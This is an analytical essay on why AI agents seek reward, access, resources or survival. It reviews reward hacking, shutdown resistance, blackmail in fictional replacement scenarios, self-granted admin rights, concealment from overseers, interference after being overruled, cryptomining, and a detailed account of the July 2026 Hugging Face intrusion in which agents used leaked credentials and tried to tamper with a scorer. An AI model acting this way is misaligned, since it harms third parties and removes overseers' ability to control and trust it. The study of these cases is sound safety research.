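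In a more worrying test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't complete its task without it. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completing the task, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

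Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models whose tendencies were already known. They trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model sided most strongly with the authority it had been trained to please. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. One had an average grader gap of 86 points, up from 33 in the original model. The other, which had apparently learned to hack less thoroughly, changed far less.

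This is fairly strong evidence that reinforcement can make a model follow its grader more closely, but it doesn't show that such a model is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. A student who consults the marking scheme may care about the marks, but may also think it is the best guide to what the question means. The study doesn't distinguish between models that value approval for its own sake and models that want it for some further purpose. The o3 checkpoints are also old and had no safety training, so the direction of the trend matters more than the percentages, which are a poor guide to current products.

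In one episode, a late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4, which is hard to explain as an attempt to understand the task better. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, but in their targeted tests two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of attempts. The checkpoints wrote about graders in only 30% to 32% of attempts, so someone relying on their written reasoning would probably have missed some cases.

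### Training before the July intrusion

After the intrusion, OpenAI used other AI systems and its latest review methods to search chains of thought from millions of attempts made while training the models involved. Besides the increase in cheating, it found an increase in out-of-bounds probing, which meant exploring and exploiting the surrounding computer systems in ways the task did not call for. This increase occurred over part of a training run for the model responsible for most of the intrusion.

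In one case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, gave itself administrator privileges and changed the time. It received a positive reward, so training made this kind of behaviour more likely.

The agent's objective came from its instructions, but the reward also reinforced the method the agent used to achieve it. Probing was especially common when a tool or internet connection the agent expected was missing. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks but can't ensure that every task in such large runs can be solved as intended. Agents could therefore learn repeatedly that when a permitted method fails, another may work.

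Communication between agents changed in a similar but more complicated way. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and some learned to improvise other ways to communicate when it was unavailable. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during the run OpenAI examined, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents weren't supposed to have, rose sharply.

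Some models also tried to hide their cheating from the automated grader, but OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. This fits the idea that the models had learned to satisfy graders, though they may simply have encountered automated graders more often than people.

These findings don't prove that the rewarded episodes caused the intrusion. OpenAI's figures would also have risen if the model had become more open about cheating in its chain of thought, and a more capable model can succeed at cheating where it would previously have failed. OpenAI could separate these possibilities by training a second model without the rewarded episodes and comparing the two, but it hasn't reported doing so. Still, the behaviour earned reward and became more common, as we would expect from reinforcement. The persona account predicts this trend much less directly.

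### Training the behaviour away

Kutasov and colleagues studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional dilemmas, for example to avoid being replaced. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had mostly covered conversations rather than tool use. In an unfamiliar situation, the models fell back on what they had learned from text about AI characters, many of whom behave badly. So the blackmail seems to have come mainly from playing such a character, whereas OpenAI's models had been rewarded for probing.

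Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant not misbehaving in dilemmas similar to those it would be tested on. This obvious remedy helped surprisingly little, reducing the model's rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

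The researchers did even better with examples in which nobody tempted the assistant. In these, a user described a difficult ethical situation and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. These examples reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, with roughly one twenty-eighth as much text as the equivalent set of direct examples. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values.

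In a separate experiment, documents about those values, together with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. On the persona account, the stories should help because they change how the model predicts an AI character will act. It is less clear why they would help if the blackmail were a habit that reward had strengthened.

But success on a test can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it. In situations far from its training, though, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained in the broader way. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training tasks encouraged it. Advice about ethics might not have helped much with the faulty tasks that OpenAI described.

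Anthropic's more recent assessment is less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe further failures in frontier models, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to very different situations, but developers can't yet rely on this happening.

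We would expect training to generalise poorly if it mostly produced habits tied to particular contexts. A model with one settled aim should be easier to change everywhere at once, provided that training reached that aim. If agents mostly act from habit, an operator can't assume that a model trained to close its accounts in one kind of system will close them in another. By the same reasoning, a model that learned to probe its surroundings on faulty training tasks may not do so in ordinary use.

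### Desperation and drives

Two runs with the same instruction, character and training can still go differently, partly because of what happens inside the model during each run. Researchers at Anthropic found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts such as desperation and calm. Changing these patterns changed the model's preferences and how often it reward hacked, blackmailed people or flattered users. The researchers call this "functional emotions" because the patterns influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do.

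In one test, reported by IT Brief Australia, an earlier, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant. It learned from the emails that there was a plan to replace it and that one of the executives responsible was having an extramarital affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of attempts. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised the rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has suggested monitoring such patterns for sudden increases, so that developers could catch harmful behaviour before it happens.

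The researchers changed the patterns directly, so we know these states can cause misbehaviour and don't merely accompany it. We know less about how much they matter in ordinary runs, where nobody strengthens them artificially. The patterns also track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text and to predicting what comes next. This fits the persona account well, since a model needs some representation of desperation to write about a desperate character.

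I don't think these states should be called drives yet. Hunger, the standard example of a drive, builds up when an animal goes without food, makes it try different ways of getting food, and subsides once it has eaten. Like hunger, the desperation pattern changes behavior, but the published results don't show that it is directed at a goal of its own, as hunger is directed at food. In the blackmail test, the scenario supplied the threat and the assistant's goals, and the pattern made the model more likely to respond to them ruthlessly. The pattern seems closer to a mood, which affects how someone pursues their aims but isn't itself an aim.

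A drive for access, by contrast, would be a state that grew stronger when an agent lost access to a system, made it try several ways of getting back in, and subsided once it succeeded, even if its task had never required the access. Researchers could test for this by monitoring the state while they removed and restored an agent's account, and by checking whether suppressing the state made the agent stop trying to get back in. If they found this pattern, "drive" would be a fair description, whether or not the agent felt anything.

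## Do agents seek access, resources or survival when nobody asks?

An agent that pursues only its task, with no drive for access itself, may still seek access to a system if access helps with most tasks. The same is true of money, computing power and the agent's own continued operation. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would converge on some of the same instrumental goals.

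Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His example was a chess-playing robot. The robot can't win games while it is off, so unless its designers take special precautions, it will resist being switched off. More computing power would help it play better, so it will also try to break into other machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some instrumental values would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many kinds of intelligent agent would probably pursue them.

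Hinton's claim that capable agents will realise they have to survive is a version of this argument, and Mitchell's example of the cup of coffee points to a gap in it. The task determines whether access would help, but whether an agent seeks it also depends on the downsides of getting it, the agent's other goals, and whether the model generates the idea at all.

### A theorem about options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent is always in one of a fixed number of states and its actions move it between them. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible.

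Suppose an agent can choose to stay permanently in one of three rooms or in a fourth state, shutdown. If it maximises its average reward over unlimited time, it will choose the state with the highest reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so in the other 18 the best policy is to avoid it.

The theorem generalises this counting. It compares two sets of long-run outcomes that an agent could reach, where relabelling states can turn the second set into part of the first. If we take any reward function and shuffle its values among the states in every possible way, the best outcome is in the first set at least as often as in the second. Shutdown leads to a single outcome, while staying active usually leaves many possible, so optimal agents of this kind tend to avoid shutdown.

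The original result guaranteed only that at least half of the shuffles favour avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the guarantee to three-quarters for an example with four resting states, like the one above. It adds that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes dying immediately the best choice.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In slightly simplified notation:

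POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V(s) − R(s) ]

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, V(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent, already in s, gets that reward whatever it does next. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state in which the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

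A working database account is an extra option in this sense. If keeping it has no downside, the agent can still do everything it could do without the account, and perhaps more.

But the theorem assumes that the agent knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy. The result about shutdown applies when the agent maximizes its average reward over unlimited time. If it maximizes only the reward from its next step, the tendency can disappear. For example, a reporting agent whose task ends on Friday loses nothing if its operator shuts it down on Saturday. A language-model agent also works with partial information and rarely acts optimally, though Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to more realistic agents.

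The theorem also counts every shuffle equally, but developers don't choose objectives by shuffling, so "most" may not hold for the objectives they do choose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to specify an objective that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem describes what would be optimal under a reward function, which may differ from what training produces if Turner is right that training with reward needn't produce an agent that pursues reward.

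### Objections to the argument

J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher, argues in *Instrumental Divergence* (2025) that less follows from random goals than Bostrom thought. He imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires and asks which choices those desires would tend to favour. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, that keep the agent's present desires, or that allow more choices later. He doesn't find a separate bias towards survival or acquiring resources. Roughly speaking, a world without the agent may suit random desires just as well as a world with it.

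This is close to the theorem, in which staying active also matters because it keeps more outcomes within reach. The remaining disagreement is about how often survival or resources multiply an agent's options, and whether the resulting bias is large enough to worry about. For example, keeping an account on a database that the agent has finished with puts almost no additional outcomes within reach.

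Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes the simpler objection that even if survival would help an agent achieve one of its goals, the agent may have others, such as respecting what people want, that count against it. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know which goals it has and how it weighs them. This seems right for language models, which developers train on many objectives at once. An agent may have learned both to finish a report and to leave other people's accounts alone, so we can't predict whether it will use someone's account just from knowing that the account would be useful.

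A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad examines, brings out what is at stake. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, in which case somebody will press it with probability g, or it can interfere and lower the probability to f. If the agent values carrying on at U and shutting down at P, it gains

(g − f) × (U − P)

by interfering. This is positive whenever the agent prefers carrying on, however slightly. The calculation assumes that the agent is indifferent to the interference itself and cares only about the result.

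Thorstad questions whether agents must be like that. When he asks his dog to drop something it has picked up on a walk, the dog drops it, although it would otherwise rather eat it. The dog's preference depends on whether he has asked. An agent could likewise prefer to finish its work unless its operator asks it to stop. Such an agent would have a reason not to interfere with the request, and the formula leaves that reason out. Developers try to give agents preferences of this kind, and experiments can show how well they have succeeded.

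### When a way back in is worth the cost

Getting access usually takes effort, which allows a more precise prediction. Suppose an agent needs 40 steps each time it gets into a system, or 60 steps once to set up a lasting way in, after which returning takes no steps. Starting afresh takes 40 steps for one return and 80 for two, so the lasting way in is worth setting up only if the agent returns at least twice.

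The table compares an agent that uses access only as a means with one that also values access for its own sake, as much as it values saving 70 steps.

| Returns the agent expects | Steps if it starts afresh | Steps if it keeps a way in | Access as a means | Access valued for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | Doesn't bother | Keeps a way in |
| 1 | 40 | 60 | Doesn't bother | Keeps a way in |
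| 2 | 80 | 60 | Keeps a way in | Keeps a way in |
| 3 | 120 | 60 | Keeps a way in | Keeps a way in |

The agents differ only in the top two rows, so we learn very little when an agent keeps access to a system it will use every week. A better test uses a system the agent expects never to return to. For example, an experimenter could tell half of the agents that the operator will delete the system that night, and count how many of them still spend the 60 steps.

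Whether the 60 steps are worth taking depends on how many times the agent expects to return, not how many times it does. If it is equally likely to need four returns or none, the average is two, which is enough to justify the steps. But half of the time the operator will find an account that was never used, so an unused account is not much evidence that the agent valued it for its own sake.

A weak preference for access would also be hard to detect. An agent that valued access at 15 steps would behave exactly like the first agent in every row of the table. It would behave differently only when it expected between 1.125 and 1.5 returns on average, and nobody is likely to measure an agent's expectations that precisely.

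Keeping access can also take less effort than giving it up. If an agent already has an account because its task required one, keeping the account takes no steps, while closing it might take five. An agent whose only goal was the report would leave the account open, much as the agents in the investment simulation failed to sell shares they no longer needed. To learn anything about motives, an experimenter has to make keeping access harder than giving it up.

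An agent's reason to keep access also depends on whether it cares about later runs, which may know nothing of the account. An agent that cared only about its own run would usually not expect to come back, so it would have less reason to keep a way in than a human intruder who plans to return for months. An agent would have more reason if its instructions, or habits from training, led it to help later runs.

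### Shutdown experiments

The best-known evidence on survival comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Thorstad describes how Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues there gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the next request for a problem would run a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

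Nobody had asked the models to stay running, but shutdown would have prevented them from solving the assigned problems. They also had no reason to think that the shutdown served any purpose. Resisting it was a means to complete the task, as instrumental convergence predicts. It could also have been a sensible response to conflicting instructions.

Schlatter and colleagues tried to resolve the conflict by telling the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but remained at 72% in Grok 4. When they made it explicit that shutdown came first even if it interrupted the work, Grok 4's resistance fell only to 67%. It fell to 2% when they told the model that this instruction should take priority over "literally any other instruction".

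Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that ambiguous instructions explained the original results. When they told three leading models that they could let the shutdown happen by continuing to ask for problems, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they said the model was being shut down because a more capable system would replace it, and that it would be wiped. The second result is stronger evidence against a survival motive, because an agent that values its survival should resist more when threatened with permanent deletion.

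Palisade replied that ambiguity couldn't be the whole explanation, because some models still resisted shutdown after clear instructions to allow it. In later experiments, it also found that resistance depended on how strongly the prompt suggested that the model's survival was at stake. Models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, even though the system prompt is supposed to carry more authority than the user's message.

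A model that resists 72% of the time after its user has told it to comply is disregarding its user, which is a problem whatever the reason. But resistance fell from 67% to 2% when the instruction was more emphatic, which is hard to reconcile with a strong interest in surviving. This looks more like the behavior of a model that has learned to give finishing the task a very high priority, but gives way when told plainly that something else ranks higher. Thorstad also notes that most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models, and that the study used only one kind of task.

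A useful variation would be to send the warning after the last maths problem. An agent that resisted only to finish its work would then have no reason to resist, so any resistance would need another explanation.

### Blackmail and replacement

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues put 16 models from several developers through much the same scenario as the email test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A fictional executive planned to shut the assistant down and was having an affair. The system prompt typically gave the assistant a goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. The Jerusalem Post reports that blackmail was most likely when a model faced replacement or when its goal conflicted with the company's plans.

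Much of this fits the pattern of the shutdown experiments. If the company has abandoned the goal in the system prompt, the assistant can pursue that goal only by staying in place, so its survival serves a goal it was given. But Lynch and colleagues also ran a version in which the replacement would pursue the same goal. The assistant's survival then did little or nothing to advance the goal, and many models still used blackmail. The models did not use blackmail when they faced neither a threat of replacement nor a goal conflict.

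This is probably the best experimental evidence of survival-seeking that no assigned task explains. It works the same way as the shared-folder test. Even so, it doesn't show that the models valued survival for its own sake. Kutasov and colleagues attributed Claude's blackmail mainly to what the models had learned from text about AI characters. A story in which an assistant discovers both a plot against it and a compromising secret strongly suggests blackmail as the next step, and a model could continue that story without any general tendency to protect itself.

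Later models behaved very differently on the same tests. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic considers the behaviour fully removed from its newer models. However, Willison (2025) quotes documentation for one of these models, Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declines to report full results because the model often wrote that it was in a test. The improvement is therefore limited evidence about whether the models seek survival.

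In their 2026 follow-up, Lynch and colleagues found agents pursuing an objective that nobody had assigned and that had little to do with access. In one scenario, an agent worked for a fictional research team that was about to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent's message history showed that it had objected on welfare grounds and that the project lead had overruled it. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the team's experiment in 19 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 and GPT-5.5 in 7. Some agents in this and other scenarios also concealed what they had done from the people or systems overseeing them.

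Interfering defeated the purpose of the experiment, so it didn't serve the assigned work. But the agent had inherited a record in which it had already taken a side, and the researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures. Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank the models. The result is still a counterexample to the view that agents misbehave only to complete their assigned tasks, although the agent gained nothing for itself.

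### Ordinary office tasks

A locked document is a more ordinary situation than a fictional plot against an assistant. In *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (2026), the security company Irregular built a simulated corporate network and gave agents three routine jobs. The prompts didn't mention security or hacking, but they did include the kind of encouragement developers often use, such as "this task is urgent and must be completed".

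In the first job, a lead agent sent another agent to fetch a document from the company's internal wiki. The second agent reported that it didn't have permission, but the lead agent refused to accept this as a reason for failing. After further exchanges, the second agent gave itself administrator access and retrieved the document. In the second job, an agent had to download a file that security software blocked because it was malware. The agent found an administrator's password, used it to remove the block and downloaded the file. In the third, a malicious user asked for a social media post containing company credentials. One agent objected, but another persuaded it that management had approved the content, and together they produced the post.

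In all three cases the access or the breach served the assigned task. The agents sought more access than anyone had given them, but each did so to get past a particular obstacle. Irregular doesn't report any agent keeping its new access for later or using it to look around. In the terms of the 40-and-60-step example, these agents did the work of getting in once and had no reason to expect that they would need to get in again.

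Irregular says that offensive behaviour occurred in "a meaningful fraction of runs", a phrase that leaves its frequency unclear. Its claim that nobody asked for this behaviour is true in that nobody requested an attack. But the agents had instructions to find a way to proceed after an error, and a "permission denied" message can look like one more error. Irregular lists these instructions among the causes, along with unrestricted tools, obstacles that would prompt a security researcher to investigate, and pairs of agents that pressured each other. An experiment that removed each cause in turn would show how much of the behaviour came from the prompt and how much from the model.

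Similar behaviour has occurred outside the laboratory. Irregular reports that in February 2026 a coding agent was blocked while trying to stop a web server, and took full administrative control of the machine without asking. Here too, the agent was pursuing its original goal.

### ROME and the cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by researchers connected with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a stranger case from the training of ROME, an agent for coding and other computer tasks. The researchers say a firewall alerted them to suspicious activity on their training servers, which they traced to the agent. Without being prompted to do either, it had opened a connection to an outside machine and diverted some of the computing power meant for training to mining cryptocurrency.

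The researchers don't identify a task that the cryptocurrency would have helped with, so as far as they report, the resources didn't serve the agent's assignment. The events seem to match what instrumental convergence predicts, since money and computing power are useful for almost anything. The researchers also describe them as instrumental side effects of letting an agent use tools freely during reinforcement learning, but something is instrumental only if it serves an end.

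The agent may have wanted money for some further aim, though there is no sign that it tried to spend any. It may also have reproduced a familiar sequence of actions, because text about intruders often describes people who take control of a server and use it to mine cryptocurrency. Or it may have had no purpose, since reinforcement learning encourages a model to try many things, including useless ones like collecting the key in Arghal and colleagues' grid.

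We could distinguish these explanations by looking at what the agent did next. An agent that wanted money for some purpose should keep track of what it had earned, protect it and eventually use it, while an agent following a familiar pattern might well start mining and then do nothing with the proceeds. Without that information, ROME is good evidence that an agent can acquire resources nobody asked it to, but weak evidence about why it does so.

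### Real websites and real companies

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reviews actions its models took on the live internet and sorts them into four categories. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

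Most of these cases show perseverance, which Anthropic, too, calls "persistence", according to a Korean summary of the review on the PyTorch forum (2026). *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes one model that got past a flaw on a university's server and another that queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. In such cases, the agent sought access to get data for its task.

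In the case that attracted most attention, the agent faced no barrier. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The false tip was harmful, but it served the assigned task and gave the agent no access, money or protection.

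Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact. As Rijo points out, Anthropic doesn't say how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs contained such behaviour. The review therefore shows what kinds of thing these agents do, but not how often. The Korean summary also reports Anthropic's view that clearer test instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures. This is plausible and fits the shutdown experiments, in which clearer instructions made a large difference.

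Anthropic examined more serious incidents in September 2026. In four security exercises, Claude models had broken into real systems while trying to retrieve a secret piece of data from a practice target. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it open. The behavior of one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, is an unusually clear example of one instrumental goal leading to another. Its plan required an account on a public software site, which required an email address, which required a phone number. To pay for the phone number, it tried payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency.

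The rest of the run suggests that the model wanted cryptocurrency only as a means. When it found a free email service, it no longer needed a phone number, so it opened the account and continued with the exercise. The ROME case lacks comparable evidence. The model was much more persistent with the exercise itself. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence.

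In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. A model that tries to end its task isn't acting as if it wanted to continue for as long as possible, although ending a task is different from ceasing to exist. Anthropic reports that models tried to stop in some of the incidents, and that it found no evidence in any incident of goals beyond the assigned task.

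Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it has already corrected itself once. In July it said that the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote, and that their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them carry on. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate independently. Still, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity. If its models often broke into systems for reasons of their own, it should have found more examples, unless its automated search methods tend to miss them.

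These problems also occurred when internet access was intentional. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet and again assigned it to retrieve a protected piece of data. The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Unlike reports of individual incidents, this rate also accounts for the runs in which nothing went wrong.

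### Did agents have a motive?

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether the agents that AI companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without anyone's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored those models.

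METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down. It expected that to change quickly, so its conclusion about means is likely to be out of date.

METR's conclusion about motive uses the word more broadly than ordinary speech does, to cover whether agents might attempt harmful actions. Ordinarily, someone with a motive for a burglary wants something the burglary would provide. In METR's sense, an agent could have a motive to start unauthorised copies of itself because it had too little computing power to finish an experiment, even if it didn't value copies, computing power or independence. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a discussion of the findings, introduces this part with the question "Why grab more compute?", and a demanding task is one possible reason.

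The word "plausibly" signals that METR was judging what agents might do if the occasion arose. That is reasonable in a risk assessment, but it isn't a finding that any agent had tried to set up its own deployment. There were also limits on what METR could publish. Companies could withdraw from the exercise without an announcement and could redact private information. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

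For a company deciding how to guard its computers, it may not matter much at first why an agent took over a server, since the company has lost control of the server either way. The motive matters more when the company decides what to do next. If the agent took the server to finish an experiment, cancelling the experiment or supplying the missing computing power should remove its reason to keep it. If the agent keeps the server anyway, the company has a different problem, which better task design alone won't solve.

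## What were the agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion after?

The July 2026 intrusion is probably the best-documented case of agents taking access they hadn't been offered. About 700 agents took part over several days. They wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so we can examine what they wanted the access for, whether they tried to keep it, and what they did once it stopped being useful.

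Most of the evidence comes from two investigations published on 26 August. OpenAI conducted one. For the other, Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They relied heavily on AI systems to analyse about 1,300 records of runs and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. It gave them free use of its models for the analysis but didn't otherwise pay them.

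### From a missing file to Hugging Face

The events began two months earlier, with tasks that agents had no legitimate way to finish. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents but had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through an internal service that agents use to install software. The attempt failed but left a file on the service. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note on the same service asking for it.

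Other agents found such notes and added their own. According to OpenAI, by 26 May agents had also found a way through the service to the internet, partly by sharing information on this improvised message board. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time, but the leaders who handled a later security alert didn't know how significant it was.

On 26 June, agents taking a security test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the service. Heavy agent activity brought it down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

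ExploitGym gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Late on 8 July, one of them concluded its task was impossible, realised it could leave messages for the others, and asked for ideas. More than 50 agents were posting within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually took part.

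On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them on the board. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. They reached 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

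### The answer and the credit for it

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an autonomous agent system had collected credentials and moved through several of the company's internal clusters. It does not identify the model or give a motive. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible and that they had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". According to OpenAI, the models broke in to take the solutions to this test from Hugging Face's database.

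What the agents took fits that account reasonably well. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was challenge solutions in five datasets. Intruders who wanted to sell data or spy on customers would presumably have accessed more.

But most of the agents on the message board didn't need the answers by then. Wijk and colleagues explain in a summary of their findings that within about four hours, agents had discovered how to work out the correct flag for any task without exploiting anything. They held back from using this method because the research paper that describes ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer, the software that marks each attempt, would also check the record of the run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned", since they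 expected the scorer to detect this.

Hundreds of agents then worked on making a cheat look legitimate. Some tried to replace the software they had to exploit with an easier version. Others tried to alter the records of their runs or interfere with the scoring. This led agents to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find earlier ExploitGym attempts that would show how the scorer worked.

OpenAI says its version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found the flag, so the whole effort was unnecessary. Many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after obtaining a flag that would have earned them a pass.

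This misunderstanding worked a little like an experiment, because it separated having the flag from getting credit for it. An agent that wanted only the flag had no reason to continue once it had one, but these agents did continue. Much of what they did next makes more sense as an attempt to pass the test than as an attempt to do the task properly, because faking evidence of an exploit doesn't accomplish the task.

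The evidence doesn't quite show that the agents wanted reward. On Turner's strict definition, a reward optimiser prefers the reward to completing the task when it can't have both. An agent with an impossible task never faced that choice. The agents had also been told in their instructions that any approach other than the intended one would fail. They may have been trying to meet the stated conditions for success, without any general interest in scores. On either reading, their objective was to pass, and access to Hugging Face was a step towards it.

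### Why 100 agents joined the attack

Wijk and colleagues looked more closely at 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most agents joined. They had AI systems read the agents' records and label every reason for joining that each agent expressed, so one agent could have several labels.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
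| Task solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective or returning a favour | 21 |

The third row shows that 66 of the 100 agents expressed an interest in infrastructure or credentials. Since 97 of the 100 were interested in the scorer, at least 63 of those 66 had both interests, so they may not have valued access in itself.

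The AI systems also estimated each agent's main reason. For about 60% of the agents, it was to understand the scorer or get its source code, and for roughly 30%, to find solutions or other agents' records. All other reasons, including access, accounted for the remaining 10% or so.

There are several reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Wijk and colleagues had no time to inspect the labels carefully, and they say the two most common motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want another agent's record for the solution it contained or for what it revealed about the scorer. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did the labelling, and the researchers found that it would often uncritically adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The sample also covers only one hour that morning, before the agents could run commands on Hugging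 Face's servers, and agents still involved that evening may have had different motives.

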